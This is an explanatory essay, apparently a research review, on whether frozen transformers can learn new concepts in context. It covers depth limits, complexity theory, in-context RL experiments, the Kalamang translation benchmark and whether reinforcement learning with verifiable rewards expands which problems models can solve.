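Nobody knows how many layers a network needs to form a new concept from earlier ones. If it needs eight, a network with 96 layers could build a chain of 12 new concepts in one pass, and if it needs two, a chain of 48. Half a dozen new concepts might be enough to get from lists of numbers to eigenvectors, though a full linear algebra course would need many more. The depth limit therefore makes Byrnes's prediction plausible for a large enough subject, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't get as far as eigenvectors.

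### Writing as a way back to the bottom

Alex accepted that a single pass has a strict limit but replied that writing tokens removes it. The top row picks a token, which enters the bottom row of the next column. A chain of dependent steps can then continue up each column in turn, so a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of about 96,000 steps. Alex sees this as the main point of reasoning models.

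A token carries little information back to the bottom, however. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the choice of one conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. The hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes up to the next, has 12,288 entries in GPT-3. At 16 bits each, that is nearly 200,000 bits, more than 10,000 times as much as one token. The ratio exaggerates the loss, because much of the hidden state may be redundant and a model can write thousands of tokens. The bottom row also looks up every token in a fixed table, so the word "matrix" starts each pass with whatever meaning training gave it. If training gave it none, the layers above have to build the concept again from an explanation in words that training did cover.

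Alex thought that a well-chosen explanation could make this quick. The model might write that a matrix is a way of transforming lists of numbers, then add details. The early layers could process this text easily and store a compact representation of the idea in their cache entries for the final full stop, for later use. Documents often introduce a term and then keep using it, so pretraining might reward a network for forming such representations.

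Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain that explanation already. He argued that the model's notes are the same kind of thing as the textbooks, so together they form an "extended textbook", and the model has a single forward pass to read it and choose a useful token. He claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

Alex agreed that this, if true, would rule out learning linear algebra in context, but still thought such a text might exist for some model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write for its own early layers, perhaps with analogies that suit it. The model could write several explanations of the same idea, notice when one wasn't working and try another. Alex conceded that this might be messy and extremely inefficient, but pointed out that human progress in linear algebra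 was too.

Byrnes's reply about the extended textbook can't be right for every kind of problem. Suppose five people sit in numbered seats and a model reads a list of 1,000 instructions, each to swap the people in two seats. If the model must give the final seating immediately, it has to work out the effect of all the swaps in one pass. If it writes down the seating after each swap, each pass needs only the latest seating and the next instruction. These notes are also just more tokens, and the weights never change, but they let the model split one long chain of steps into many short ones.

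Notes help here because five names in order sum up everything that has happened so far, and a few layers can process them. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on a further claim, that no text can sum up a half-learned field in a form that a few layers can process. He may be right, since mathematical notation is compact but helps only people who have already learned what it stands for. But this claim is a conjecture about how concepts work, and it doesn't follow from the depth limit.

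### What theorists have proved

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in a class called TC0 when it answers in a single pass. They assumed that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

TC0 is a class of problems defined by circuits of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A problem belongs to TC0 if, for every input length n, a circuit of these gates solves it, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and the longest path through the circuit stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n. Despite their limited depth, these circuits can multiply, divide and sort, so no theorem rules out a model getting from 17 × 24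 to 408 in one pass.

Most theorists believe that the seating problem for lists of arbitrary length is outside TC0, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. So although one pass provably can't solve problems outside TC0, the claim that a particular task is outside TC0 usually rests on an unproved assumption.

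These results also concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they have little bearing on a single textbook. A thousand sequential steps don't always require a thousand layers, either. In the seating problem, the network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so handle 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers can solve such problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. This shortcut works because we can combine two swaps without knowing who is sitting where. It is hard to see how a reader could combine two theorems about eigenvectors before knowing what a matrix is, so Byrnes has some reason to think that learning a field has no equivalent shortcut.

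*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how writing intermediate steps before answering expands the range of problems a transformer can solve.

| Tokens written before answering an input of n tokens | What some setting of the weights can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more, at most |
| About n | Every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the seating problem |
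| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The results in the last two rows assume a small change to how transformers normally rescale their activations. P includes ordinary learning algorithms, such as a fixed number of steps of gradient descent on a neural network. Some transformer with frozen weights could therefore run one of these algorithms if it wrote enough text. Fixed weights do not rule out a learning process in principle.

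### Why emulation is not enough

This theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Training reinforces only what improves performance within a single text or task, so it does not reinforce a learning process that starts to help only much later.

Speed is another problem. Suppose a small network that plays Breakout has a million weights, and training changes all of them a million times. A language model that emulated this training in writing would have to produce 10^12 new values. At one token per value and 100 tokens a second, that would take about 317 years, not counting the arithmetic needed to calculate them. A single graphics processor could train such a network in days.

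A model with access to a computer could write the training program and run it. But then the learning would happen in the weights of the network that plays Breakout, and Byrnes would say the system worked because it included a real learning algorithm.

The 317-year estimate doesn't count against everything Alex has in mind. A student doesn't learn linear algebra by doing gradient descent on paper, and a language model might not have to either. It could learn from explanations and examples, each of which changes its later behaviour far more than one arithmetic operation does. The theorems don't show whether an efficient process of this kind exists, because they apply equally to clever and wasteful algorithms that run in polynomial time.

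### Gradient descent within a forward pass

A transformer can also perform some learning steps without writing anything. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied a simple task in which the context contains N examples, each pairing an input x_i with an output y_i, and the model must predict the output for a new input x. One standard method is to look for a matrix W such that Wx_i is close to every y_i, and to improve W by gradient descent on the squared error. If W starts at zero and the step size is η, the prediction after one step is

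Wx = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

This is a form of attention, with x as the query, the x_i as the keys and the y_i as the values. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of simplified attention, without the usual step that makes the attention weights add up to 1, can compute it exactly.

For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), so the rule is to multiply by 3, and the new input is 4. With η = 0.2, the first layer predicts 0.1 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 6, which is equivalent to using a multiplier of 1.5. The layer then subtracts 1.5 times each input in the context from the matching output, leaving 1.5 and 3. The second layer does the same calculation with these remainders and adds 3 to the prediction, making 9. Each further layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches the correct answer, 12. The transformer's effective multiplier rises from 1.5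 towards 3, but none of its weights change.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on many random problems of this type and found that the transformers behaved much like gradient descent, with about one step per layer. One of Byrnes's readers concluded that a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent in a pass, regardless of its context length or training. This follows from the grid if the network computes the steps one after another, but it might reach the same result by a faster method.

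*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers do use one. Their successive layers closely match Newton's method, which squares the remaining relative error at each step, and each middle layer does the work of about three steps. For the multiplier in the example, the two methods give these estimates:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
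|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 2.8125 |
| 4 | 2.8125 | 2.9883 |
| 5 | 2.9063 | 2.99995 |

Gradient descent needs 16 steps to get as close as Newton's method does in five, so a limit on the number of steps is not a limit on how much a model can learn in one pass. But depth still matters, because *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves lower bounds on the number of layers needed to solve a varied set of regression problems. In the least restricted case, the bound grows with the logarithm of the condition number, which measures how unevenly the examples vary in different directions. This growth is slow, because a condition number a thousand times larger adds only about ten to its base-2 logarithm.

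Linear regression is unusually easy to learn because there is a formula for the answer, which Newton's method exploits. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for training a deep network to play Breakout. One published construction uses 2N + 4 transformer layers to simulate each step of training a network with N layers. A four-layer network would therefore take 12 transformer layers per step, and a 96-layer transformer could simulate eight steps. A better construction might need fewer layers, but eight steps is far short of the million in the example above. Byrnes cites von Oswald and colleagues for his concession about a few weight updates.

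It is also unclear how much of this applies to LLMs. The transformers trained in these studies were small, performed only regression, and often used simplified attention. Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary language models do anything like gradient descent when they learn from examples in their context.

### What recurrence would change

A reader who found Byrnes's argument about serial depth convincing asked what would happen if the first layer could receive the last layer's result for the previous token. A network that feeds its results back into itself is called recurrent. In the grid, the top of every column would connect to the bottom of the next, and this connection could carry the whole hidden state instead of 17 bits.

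Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), at Google DeepMind, describe the problem this would solve. When a transformer tracks a changing situation, each new event moves its representation of the situation to a higher layer, because each update depends on the previous one. The lower layers can't access the updated representation, and eventually the network runs out of layers. Models can get around this by writing out their reasoning or by "thinking" in hidden states, but Mozer and colleagues consider both methods inefficient in computation and memory.

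The reader who proposed the change also imagined a sceptic objecting that the first layer's weights still couldn't interpret new concepts. An optimist could reply that they don't need to, because the weights would hold a rule for learning and the activations would hold what the system had learned. This reply is sound in principle. The code that trains a Q network to play Breakout contains nothing about how to play the game, and it stays the same throughout training while the numbers it works on change. A frozen recurrent network could work the same way, with its weights as the code and its hidden state as the numbers.

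Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle for a recurrent network with, say, a billion numbers in its hidden state. He strongly believes that training would never find the right update rule in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learning algorithm directly. He did not derive either claim. Another reader reported training a small recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 rounds, and the network kept learning successfully up to round 100. That strategy only has to track how often it has tried each machine and what each has paid, so the result shows that training a network to imitate a learning rule can work when the rule is very simple.

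Recurrence also slows training. Developers can train a transformer on all the tokens of a document at once, because no column depends on the top of the one before. With the extra connections, a 96-layer network would have to process a 100,000-token document in 9.6 million consecutive steps. State-space models, a popular alternative to transformers, train quickly because they pass information along each row with an update simple enough to compute in parallel. But in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Sabharwal and Jackson Petty proved that the usual versions can't go beyond TC0 in one pass either.

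A model that learned in context for years would also have to store an enormous amount of text. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, argue that ordinary attention is unsuitable because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. A context of 10 million tokens is 78 times as long as one of 128,000 but requires about 6,100 times as many comparisons between tokens. According to Hazy Research, the code of one widely used mathematical library, NumPy, takes up 9.3 million tokens. A parametric form of attention would summarize past text in a limited set of numbers and update them as the model reads. Those numbers would behave much like weights that change during use, so such a system might satisfy both Alex and Byrnes without settling which of them was right about transformers.

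Even with unlimited context, it might matter whether a model stores what it learns in its context or in its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in context probably only recombines representations the model already has, while changing the weights could create new abstractions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and good memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Both could be true, because most practical work may not require new abstractions. The complexity results can't be used to test either claim, since they are about the number of steps in a computation and don't distinguish new concepts from new arrangements of old ones.

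Researchers could learn more from a small version of the linear algebra experiment by inventing a field in which each concept depends on the one before, keeping it out of the training data, and measuring how far along the chain models of different depths can get. If Byrnes is right, deeper models should get further, but letting a model write notes should hardly help. If Alex is right, a model trained to write good notes should get much further than its number of layers would otherwise allow.

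## Experiments on learning new material from context

Years before Byrnes described his Breakout thought experiment, researchers at DeepMind ran a very similar experiment and reported the opposite result. They trained a transformer to imitate reinforcement learning agents while the agents were still learning. The transformer then got better at new tasks through trial and error, with its weights frozen. Byrnes thinks people have misunderstood what it learned.

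### Imitating a learner

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used several simple environments. One, Dark Room, is a 9-by-9 grid with a goal that the agent can't see. The agent starts in the centre, knows only its own coordinates, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it stands on the goal. After 20 steps it goes back to the centre for another episode. The goal stays in the same place, so the agent can do better next time. Moving the goal to another square makes a new task.

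In the first stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning program learned many such tasks from scratch by changing its weights. The researchers saved its whole history on each task, from random moves at the start to skilled play. They then trained a transformer with only four layers to predict the program's next move from the preceding history, which could cover several episodes. Because the program improves over each history, the transformer can predict its moves well only by inferring how skilled the program is at that point and what slightly better play would look like.

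To test the transformer, Laskin and colleagues froze its weights, emptied its context and gave it new goals. It explored at first and then improved from episode to episode until it played almost perfectly. It needed less experience than the teacher had needed, although the teacher ended up slightly better. A second transformer, trained only on records of expert play, mostly failed to improve, so the first one's ability to improve came from training on records of the teacher's learning.

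The number of training tasks mattered too. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Transformers trained on 18 tasks or fewer learned nothing on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

The clearest evidence that the transformer copied a way of learning comes from a game with ten slot machines and 100 turns. The teacher followed the same standard strategy that one of Byrnes's readers taught to a small recurrent network. This strategy favours machines that have paid well or have rarely been tried. During training, the odd-numbered machines were usually the good ones, and in the test the even-numbered ones were. A student that had only memorized which machines usually paid well would have kept playing the odd ones. Laskin and colleagues' transformer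 did nearly as well as the teacher's strategy. But, as in the reader's experiment, the strategy is very simple.

### What the student may have learned instead

*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, a forum post, points out that a much simpler rule would succeed in Dark Room. The rule is to return to the goal square if an earlier episode in the context reached it, and otherwise to wander. A transformer that follows this rule has learned nearly everything in training, including how to move and that goals stay still. It only has to learn in context which of 81 squares holds the goal, which is about 6.3 bits. Locating both a key and a door takes 12.7 bits.

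The simple rule would also explain why the transformer trained on experts did badly. Experts reach the goal in every episode, so their records contain no examples of what to do after missing it. The post presents the rule as a strong suspicion, and its author didn't examine the network to check. The author would have seen strong evidence of a general learning procedure if a transformer trained only in Dark Room had succeeded at a very different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

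The transformer's context also held only the most recent steps, and two to four episodes' worth was enough for nearly perfect play. Over a test of 1,000 episodes, new episodes replaced old ones in the context. Late in the test, the transformer was working from a few recent successes, and the first few hundred episodes affected its play only through their influence on those.

Byrnes relies on this post and generalizes its point. In the comments under his own post of March 2026, he distinguishes between learning things from a teacher and learning from a teacher how to learn. Suppose he watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat the final opponent in a video game, and then beats it himself on his second attempt. His progress looks much faster than his friend's, but he has only learned how to beat that opponent and has not become a better learner. The fact that a student improves faster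 than its teacher is therefore weak evidence that it has acquired the teacher's learning process.

Byrnes concludes that nobody has demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning "at least in the sense that matters". Part of the dispute is over what the term means. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to agents that solve new tasks without updating their parameters, by conditioning on context such as a record of their own actions and observations. Dark Room counts under that definition. Byrnes wants to see a frozen network discover complicated strategies that nobody has shown it, as ordinary reinforcement learning programs routinely do.

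### New bodies and random worlds

Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, tested a transformer on simulated robots that did not appear in its training data. Its teacher had never faced these robots, so the transformer could not be repeating the teacher's solution. The teacher was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned to make a four-legged robot walk. The researchers made many copies of PPO's training record and scrambled each one differently, mixing the sensor readings and motor commands by random formulas. No single way of walking fits all the copies, so the transformer has to work out from experience what its sensors and motors do.

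After this training, the transformer improved, with its weights frozen, at controlling a jointed arm, a two-legged runner and a cart that balances a pole. But its progress on these new robots stopped early, and it ended far below PPO's level. The variety in the training was essential, since in a separate test without scrambling, a transformer trained on walking in one direction could not learn to walk in the other.

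Byrnes was not convinced, because he wanted to know how well random movements would have scored and suspected that the researchers had used a badly tuned version of PPO. The reader who had recommended the work pointed to a graph for the original four-legged robot, in which the student seemed to score far higher than its teacher. Byrnes replied that the graph probably showed only the beginning of the teacher's training, while the student had also learned from later parts, when the teacher performed better. The reader agreed that he had misread the graph, but still thought the results on the other robots might show real learning.

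Those results are harder for Byrnes to explain away than the graph, because no teacher had shown the transformer how to balance a pole. They suggest that it had learned some general method of improving. The method was weak, though, and the early halt is roughly what Byrnes would expect if learning in context can replace only a small number of weight updates. The halt could also come from the short context and narrow training data, as Kirsch and colleagues suggest when they propose extending both.

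Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, extended both a long way. Their worlds are tables of random numbers that give, for each state and action, the chances of moving to other states and the rewards for doing so. They arranged the tables so that an agent moving at random would hardly ever reach the most valuable states. Their model, OmniRL, trained on six billion steps in total, in sequences of up to 512,000 steps.

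OmniRL learns to predict the best possible move at each step, rather than to imitate a teacher's progress. A program can calculate that move because it has the world's table. Seven kinds of player, some good and some bad, generate the experience. Lee, Xie and colleagues had earlier trained a transformer on optimal moves in much the same way in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. A new world has a new table, so remembering the best moves from an old world doesn't help, and the model has to learn how the new one works from its own experience. Wang and colleagues report that OmniRL could do this in tasks unlike those in its training set.

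This result required at least 10,000 different training worlds. With fewer, the model mostly learned to recognize which kind of world it was in. Models that could handle a wider range of worlds also took longer to adapt to each one. The reader who recommended OmniRL to Byrnes noted that it did not beat a decent PPO agent trained on the test task itself, and that it works with only a limited set of inputs and actions.

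OmniRL has far more to learn in context than an agent in Dark Room. A world with 64 states and five actions has 320 combinations of state and action, each with its own consequences. The model must chain these separate facts together to plan a route, but they are all of the same kind. It never has to form a concept from one set of facts before it can understand the next, as a student of linear algebra does. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much a frozen model can learn than of how far it can build one new idea on another.

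All these networks were specially trained to learn from trial and error. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) studied an ordinary language model, Llama 3 70B, on three simple reinforcement learning tasks described in text. The researchers found activations inside the model that closely track the temporal difference error, the same kind of error that training reduces in a deep Q network. When they interfered with these activations, the effects indicated that the model was using them to estimate how good its moves were. Llama had apparently picked up part of a learning rule from pretraining on text, although that training wasn't designed to teach it one. The tasks were small, so the results don't show whether the rule could support millions of steps of improvement.

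Other researchers have rewarded a language model for doing well over several consecutive attempts at the same task, with the earlier attempts kept in its context. In environments it had not trained on, the model learned from its mistakes about as well as GPT-5.2 did, again without any change to its weights. This supports Alex's suggestion that reinforcement learning can teach a model to learn in context, at least over a handful of attempts.

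### Stopping the teacher early

Byrnes proposes a control that would distinguish the two kinds of learning. In a single environment, the training data would stop well before the teacher had finished improving, and the frozen student would then play on. A student that had learned only what the teacher knew should level off at about the teacher's last recorded score, while one that had learned how to learn should keep improving, as the teacher would have. Byrnes found it suspicious that Kirsch and colleagues did not report such an obvious test. Laskin and colleagues' main experiments can't distinguish the two either, because their procedure runs each teacher until it has converged on the best way to play.

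For *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023), Ilya Zisman and colleagues recorded a player of fixed skill instead of a real learner, and mixed in random moves, fewer over time, so that the record looked like learning. Even when the records never showed good play, a model trained on them scored about twice as much as the best player in its data. On its face, this is the result that Byrnes said nobody had shown, or fairly close to it.

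However, their tasks were hidden-goal problems like those of Laskin and colleagues, where a simple rule can beat a clumsy teacher. A student can also do better than its teacher without discovering anything, just by leaving out the teacher's random mistakes. Suppose a goal is ten steps away and the teacher has a 70% chance of making each move correctly. The teacher completes the direct route in about 3% of attempts, while a student that always picks the teacher's most common move completes it every time.

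The same thing happens in chess. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on games by weak players and found that it could sometimes play better than any of them. It did so when the researchers made it favour its most probable moves, which averaged away individual players' errors. For Byrnes's purposes, therefore, a student model has to find a strategy that is missing from its data, not just beat its teacher.

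Breakout would make a good test. Deep Q networks that train on it for long enough learn to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where it bounces around and destroys many bricks. Researchers could train a transformer only on the part of each run before any tunnel appears, then freeze its weights and let it play for as many steps as the Q network needed to learn tunneling. If the transformer began to dig tunnels, that would be a serious problem for Byrnes's argument. If it just hit the ball more reliably, he could say that it was imitating the Q network with fewer mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a test that rules out this explanation.

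Even a clear failure would be limited evidence, because the transformer in such a test would probably be small and know only about Breakout. A language model could guess from general knowledge that getting behind a wall might be useful. This would improve its score but make the result harder to interpret, since people have often written about the tunnel.

### A language from one book

Reading a textbook is closer to what Byrnes has in mind when he talks about new sciences. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) tested this with Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and was almost absent from the models' training. They gave the models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences.

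The benchmark scores translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they share with a reference translation. It compares the results with those of a person who had studied the same materials.

| Direction | Best model in 2023 | Person with the same materials |
|---|---|---|
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

Those models could take in only parts of the book at a time. In 2024, Google put the whole grammar into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro and reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the person had. Many people took this as a demonstration that a frozen model can learn a skill by reading a textbook.

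In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book improved translation. A grammar contains explanations, such as a rule about which ending marks the object of a verb, and example sentences with translations. The researchers gave models one or the other, and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model whose weights were trained on the example sentences did about as well as a language model that had the book in context.

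This supports Byrnes to some extent. The models made little use of the book's explanations, which are the part most like a mathematics textbook, with technical terms that refer to one another. They seem to have matched words and patterns from the examples, which requires much less new understanding. They also struggled to apply a set of rules even though they already knew the concepts in which those rules were written, since linguistic terms such as "suffix" and "object" occur throughout the training data.

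But a short summary of the language's grammatical features did help the models judge whether a sentence was grammatical and label the parts of its words. People also learn to translate largely from examples, so relying on examples is not in itself a sign of shallow learning. Aycock and colleagues tested models from 2024, which did not write long chains of thought before answering. A current model could in principle look up each rule and apply it step by step, so researchers should repeat the comparison before treating its result as a fact about LLMs in general.

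### Unfamiliar rules and old libraries

*CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Fudan University, tests a wider range of material. Experts wrote 500 long contexts containing information that should not be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country, the manual for a new product or data from an experiment. The 1,899 tasks depend on this information. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks it tried, so what it had learned in training was little help.

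With the contexts supplied, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best score among the ten models in the first results. The average was 17.2%. Models did particularly badly when they had to infer a law from data rather than apply rules stated in the context. OpenAI and its competitors have released much more capable models since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

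The scoring also makes the results look worse than they might, because an answer must meet every requirement of a task to count as a solution. The benchmark has 31,607 requirements, or nearly 17 per task. If a model met each one independently with a probability of 92%, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Requirements within a task are surely related, so the real proportion may be rather different. But a model that learns most of what is in the context and makes a mistake or two in using it could score 23.7%. That would be a problem of reliability, which developers have often been able to reduce, whereas Byrnes predicts that models will fail to understand.

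Most of the contexts present new content in a familiar form. A model trained on thousands of legal codes has already learned the concepts of a statute, a penalty and an exemption, and the law of an invented country rearranges them. Testing whether a model can learn linear algebra from context requires one that lacks the concepts of linear algebra. One way to get such a model is to train it only on old books.

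Several groups have trained language models only on old text. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B on text from before various dates between 1913 and 1946, mainly as a tool for studying the past. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931, and described it in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They also put a few short programs in Python, a language invented decades after that text was written, into the model's context and asked it to write others.

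The model solved few problems, far fewer than a similar model trained on text from the web. Most of its correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting case, it had a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to write the decoding function. It had evidently connected the unfamiliar notation with the idea of reversing an operation, which people understood long before 1931. Larger models of this kind did better than smaller ones.

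The results are consistent with both an optimistic view and Byrnes's. An optimist can say that a model with no knowledge of computers began to program from a handful of examples and that scaling helps, while Byrnes can say that it combined old ideas in new notation and got no further than the basics. The experiment also wasn't a fair test of what a frozen model could learn with good teaching, because the lesson was very short and the model had no textbook to explain what a program is.

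Training a model only on old text has drawbacks as a way to run Byrnes's test. Mathematicians worked out the basic theory of matrices in the 1850s, so a model trained on text from before 1931 may already know some linear algebra. An earlier cutoff would exclude that work but leave far less than the roughly 260 billion tokens from before 1931, which is already less than a twentieth of what Olmo was pretrained on. A model trained on so little text may fail at the textbook because it is weak overall. It is also hard to keep later ideas out of old collections, since they can enter through a modern preface or a wrongly dated scan.

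Byrnes's other version of the test, which removes the subject from modern text, would avoid the shortage of text. Researchers could train one model with the subject and one without, then give both the same textbook and the same questions, ordered by how many new concepts each answer needs. If the model trained without the subject kept up on the early chapters but fell further behind as the concepts accumulated, that would be good evidence for the limit on depth that Byrnes predicts. If it kept up to the end and then proved things that were not in the book, his prediction would be wrong. That result would show that a frozen model can learn deeply, but not that it can keep what it learns. The main obstacle is the cost of two full pretraining runs, one of which would deliberately produce a model that is worse at mathematics.

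## Does reinforcement learning enlarge the set of solvable problems?

A model that can't learn something from its context might still learn it in training, when its weights can change. Most people agree that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, raises scores. But they disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve new problems, as self-play did for AlphaZero, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If the latter is true, pretraining limits which problems an LLM can solve, and more reinforcement learning won't change that limit.

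### Rare successes and impossible ones

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers ask it the same question many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@256 | pass@8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | almost 100% |
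| 0.01% | 2.5% | 56% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k answers from the n would include at least one correct answer. If two of 256 answers are correct, a random choice of 128 contains neither about 25% of the time, so pass@128 is about 75%.

No finite number of failed attempts can show that success is impossible rather than rare. After 256 failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below 1.2%, and after 8,192 failures, that it is below 0.037%. The chance is never zero, because an LLM gives every token some probability and could therefore produce any answer short enough for it to write. The claim that RLVR only makes already possible answers more likely is therefore trivially true, unless we specify how unlikely an answer must be to count as impossible.

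The size of a solvable set also depends on the success rate we require. If a problem counts as solvable only when the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, RLVR clearly enlarges the set. The debate is about whether it still does so under a much weaker requirement, such as one success in several hundred attempts.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion, and sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. With one attempt per problem, the models did better after RLVR. But as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them.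 On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-weight model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not practised:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
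| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it solved about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

The decline is less general than the main result suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six versions of the training algorithm, three slightly beat the starting model's pass@256 on the 821 problems, and all six did so on an easier set. These figures are better evidence that RLVR adds little at large k than that it always lowers the score.

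The way RLVR learns explains why it might add little. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work through the arithmetic of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets the score

(r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards),

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, and the update shifts the weights accordingly. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time. With a chance of 0.01%, it does so less than once in a thousand groups. So the problems furthest beyond the model's ability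 provide almost no training signal.

Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns by imitating worked answers from a stronger model. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, did better than its own starting model at every k. The small model evidently had room for more ability than RLVR had given it. But distillation requires a stronger model to imitate, which a developer's best model does not have.

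### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RLVR would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that prolonged training extended what a model with 1.5 billion weights could solve, especially on puzzles where it had done poorly before the training. They trained it for far longer than usual and took several measures to keep its answers varied. For example, they penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, and periodically updated that copy so that the model could keep changing.

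In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the ProRL model with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on *ProRL*, so the test was not fully independent, but their involvement makes the mostly unfavourable findings more credible. The table gives the share of questions solved, with the starting model first and ProRL second.

| Task | 1 attempt | 1,024 attempts | Most attempts tested |
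|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of dice rolls | 0%, 18% | 48%, 100% | 100%, 100% (8,192) |
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0%, 88% | 41%, 100% | 90%, 100% (4,096) |
| Planning how to move boxes | 2%, 10% | 25%, 37% | 35%, 49% (16,384) |
| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 100%, 88% | 100%, 88% (1,024) |

The starting model solved every dice question when given 8,192 attempts. With four attempts, it solved none and ProRL solved 82%, so that result alone would have wrongly suggested that RLVR had created the ability. ProRL kept its lead on the box puzzles but lost ground on family relationships.

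Across all the mathematics, science, programming and other benchmarks in their main comparison, Wu and colleagues found 48 questions that only a later version of ProRL solved and 175 that only the starting model solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that rarely solves a question may or may not solve it in a given test. But chance would add about equally to both counts, so it can't explain why the second is more than three times the first.

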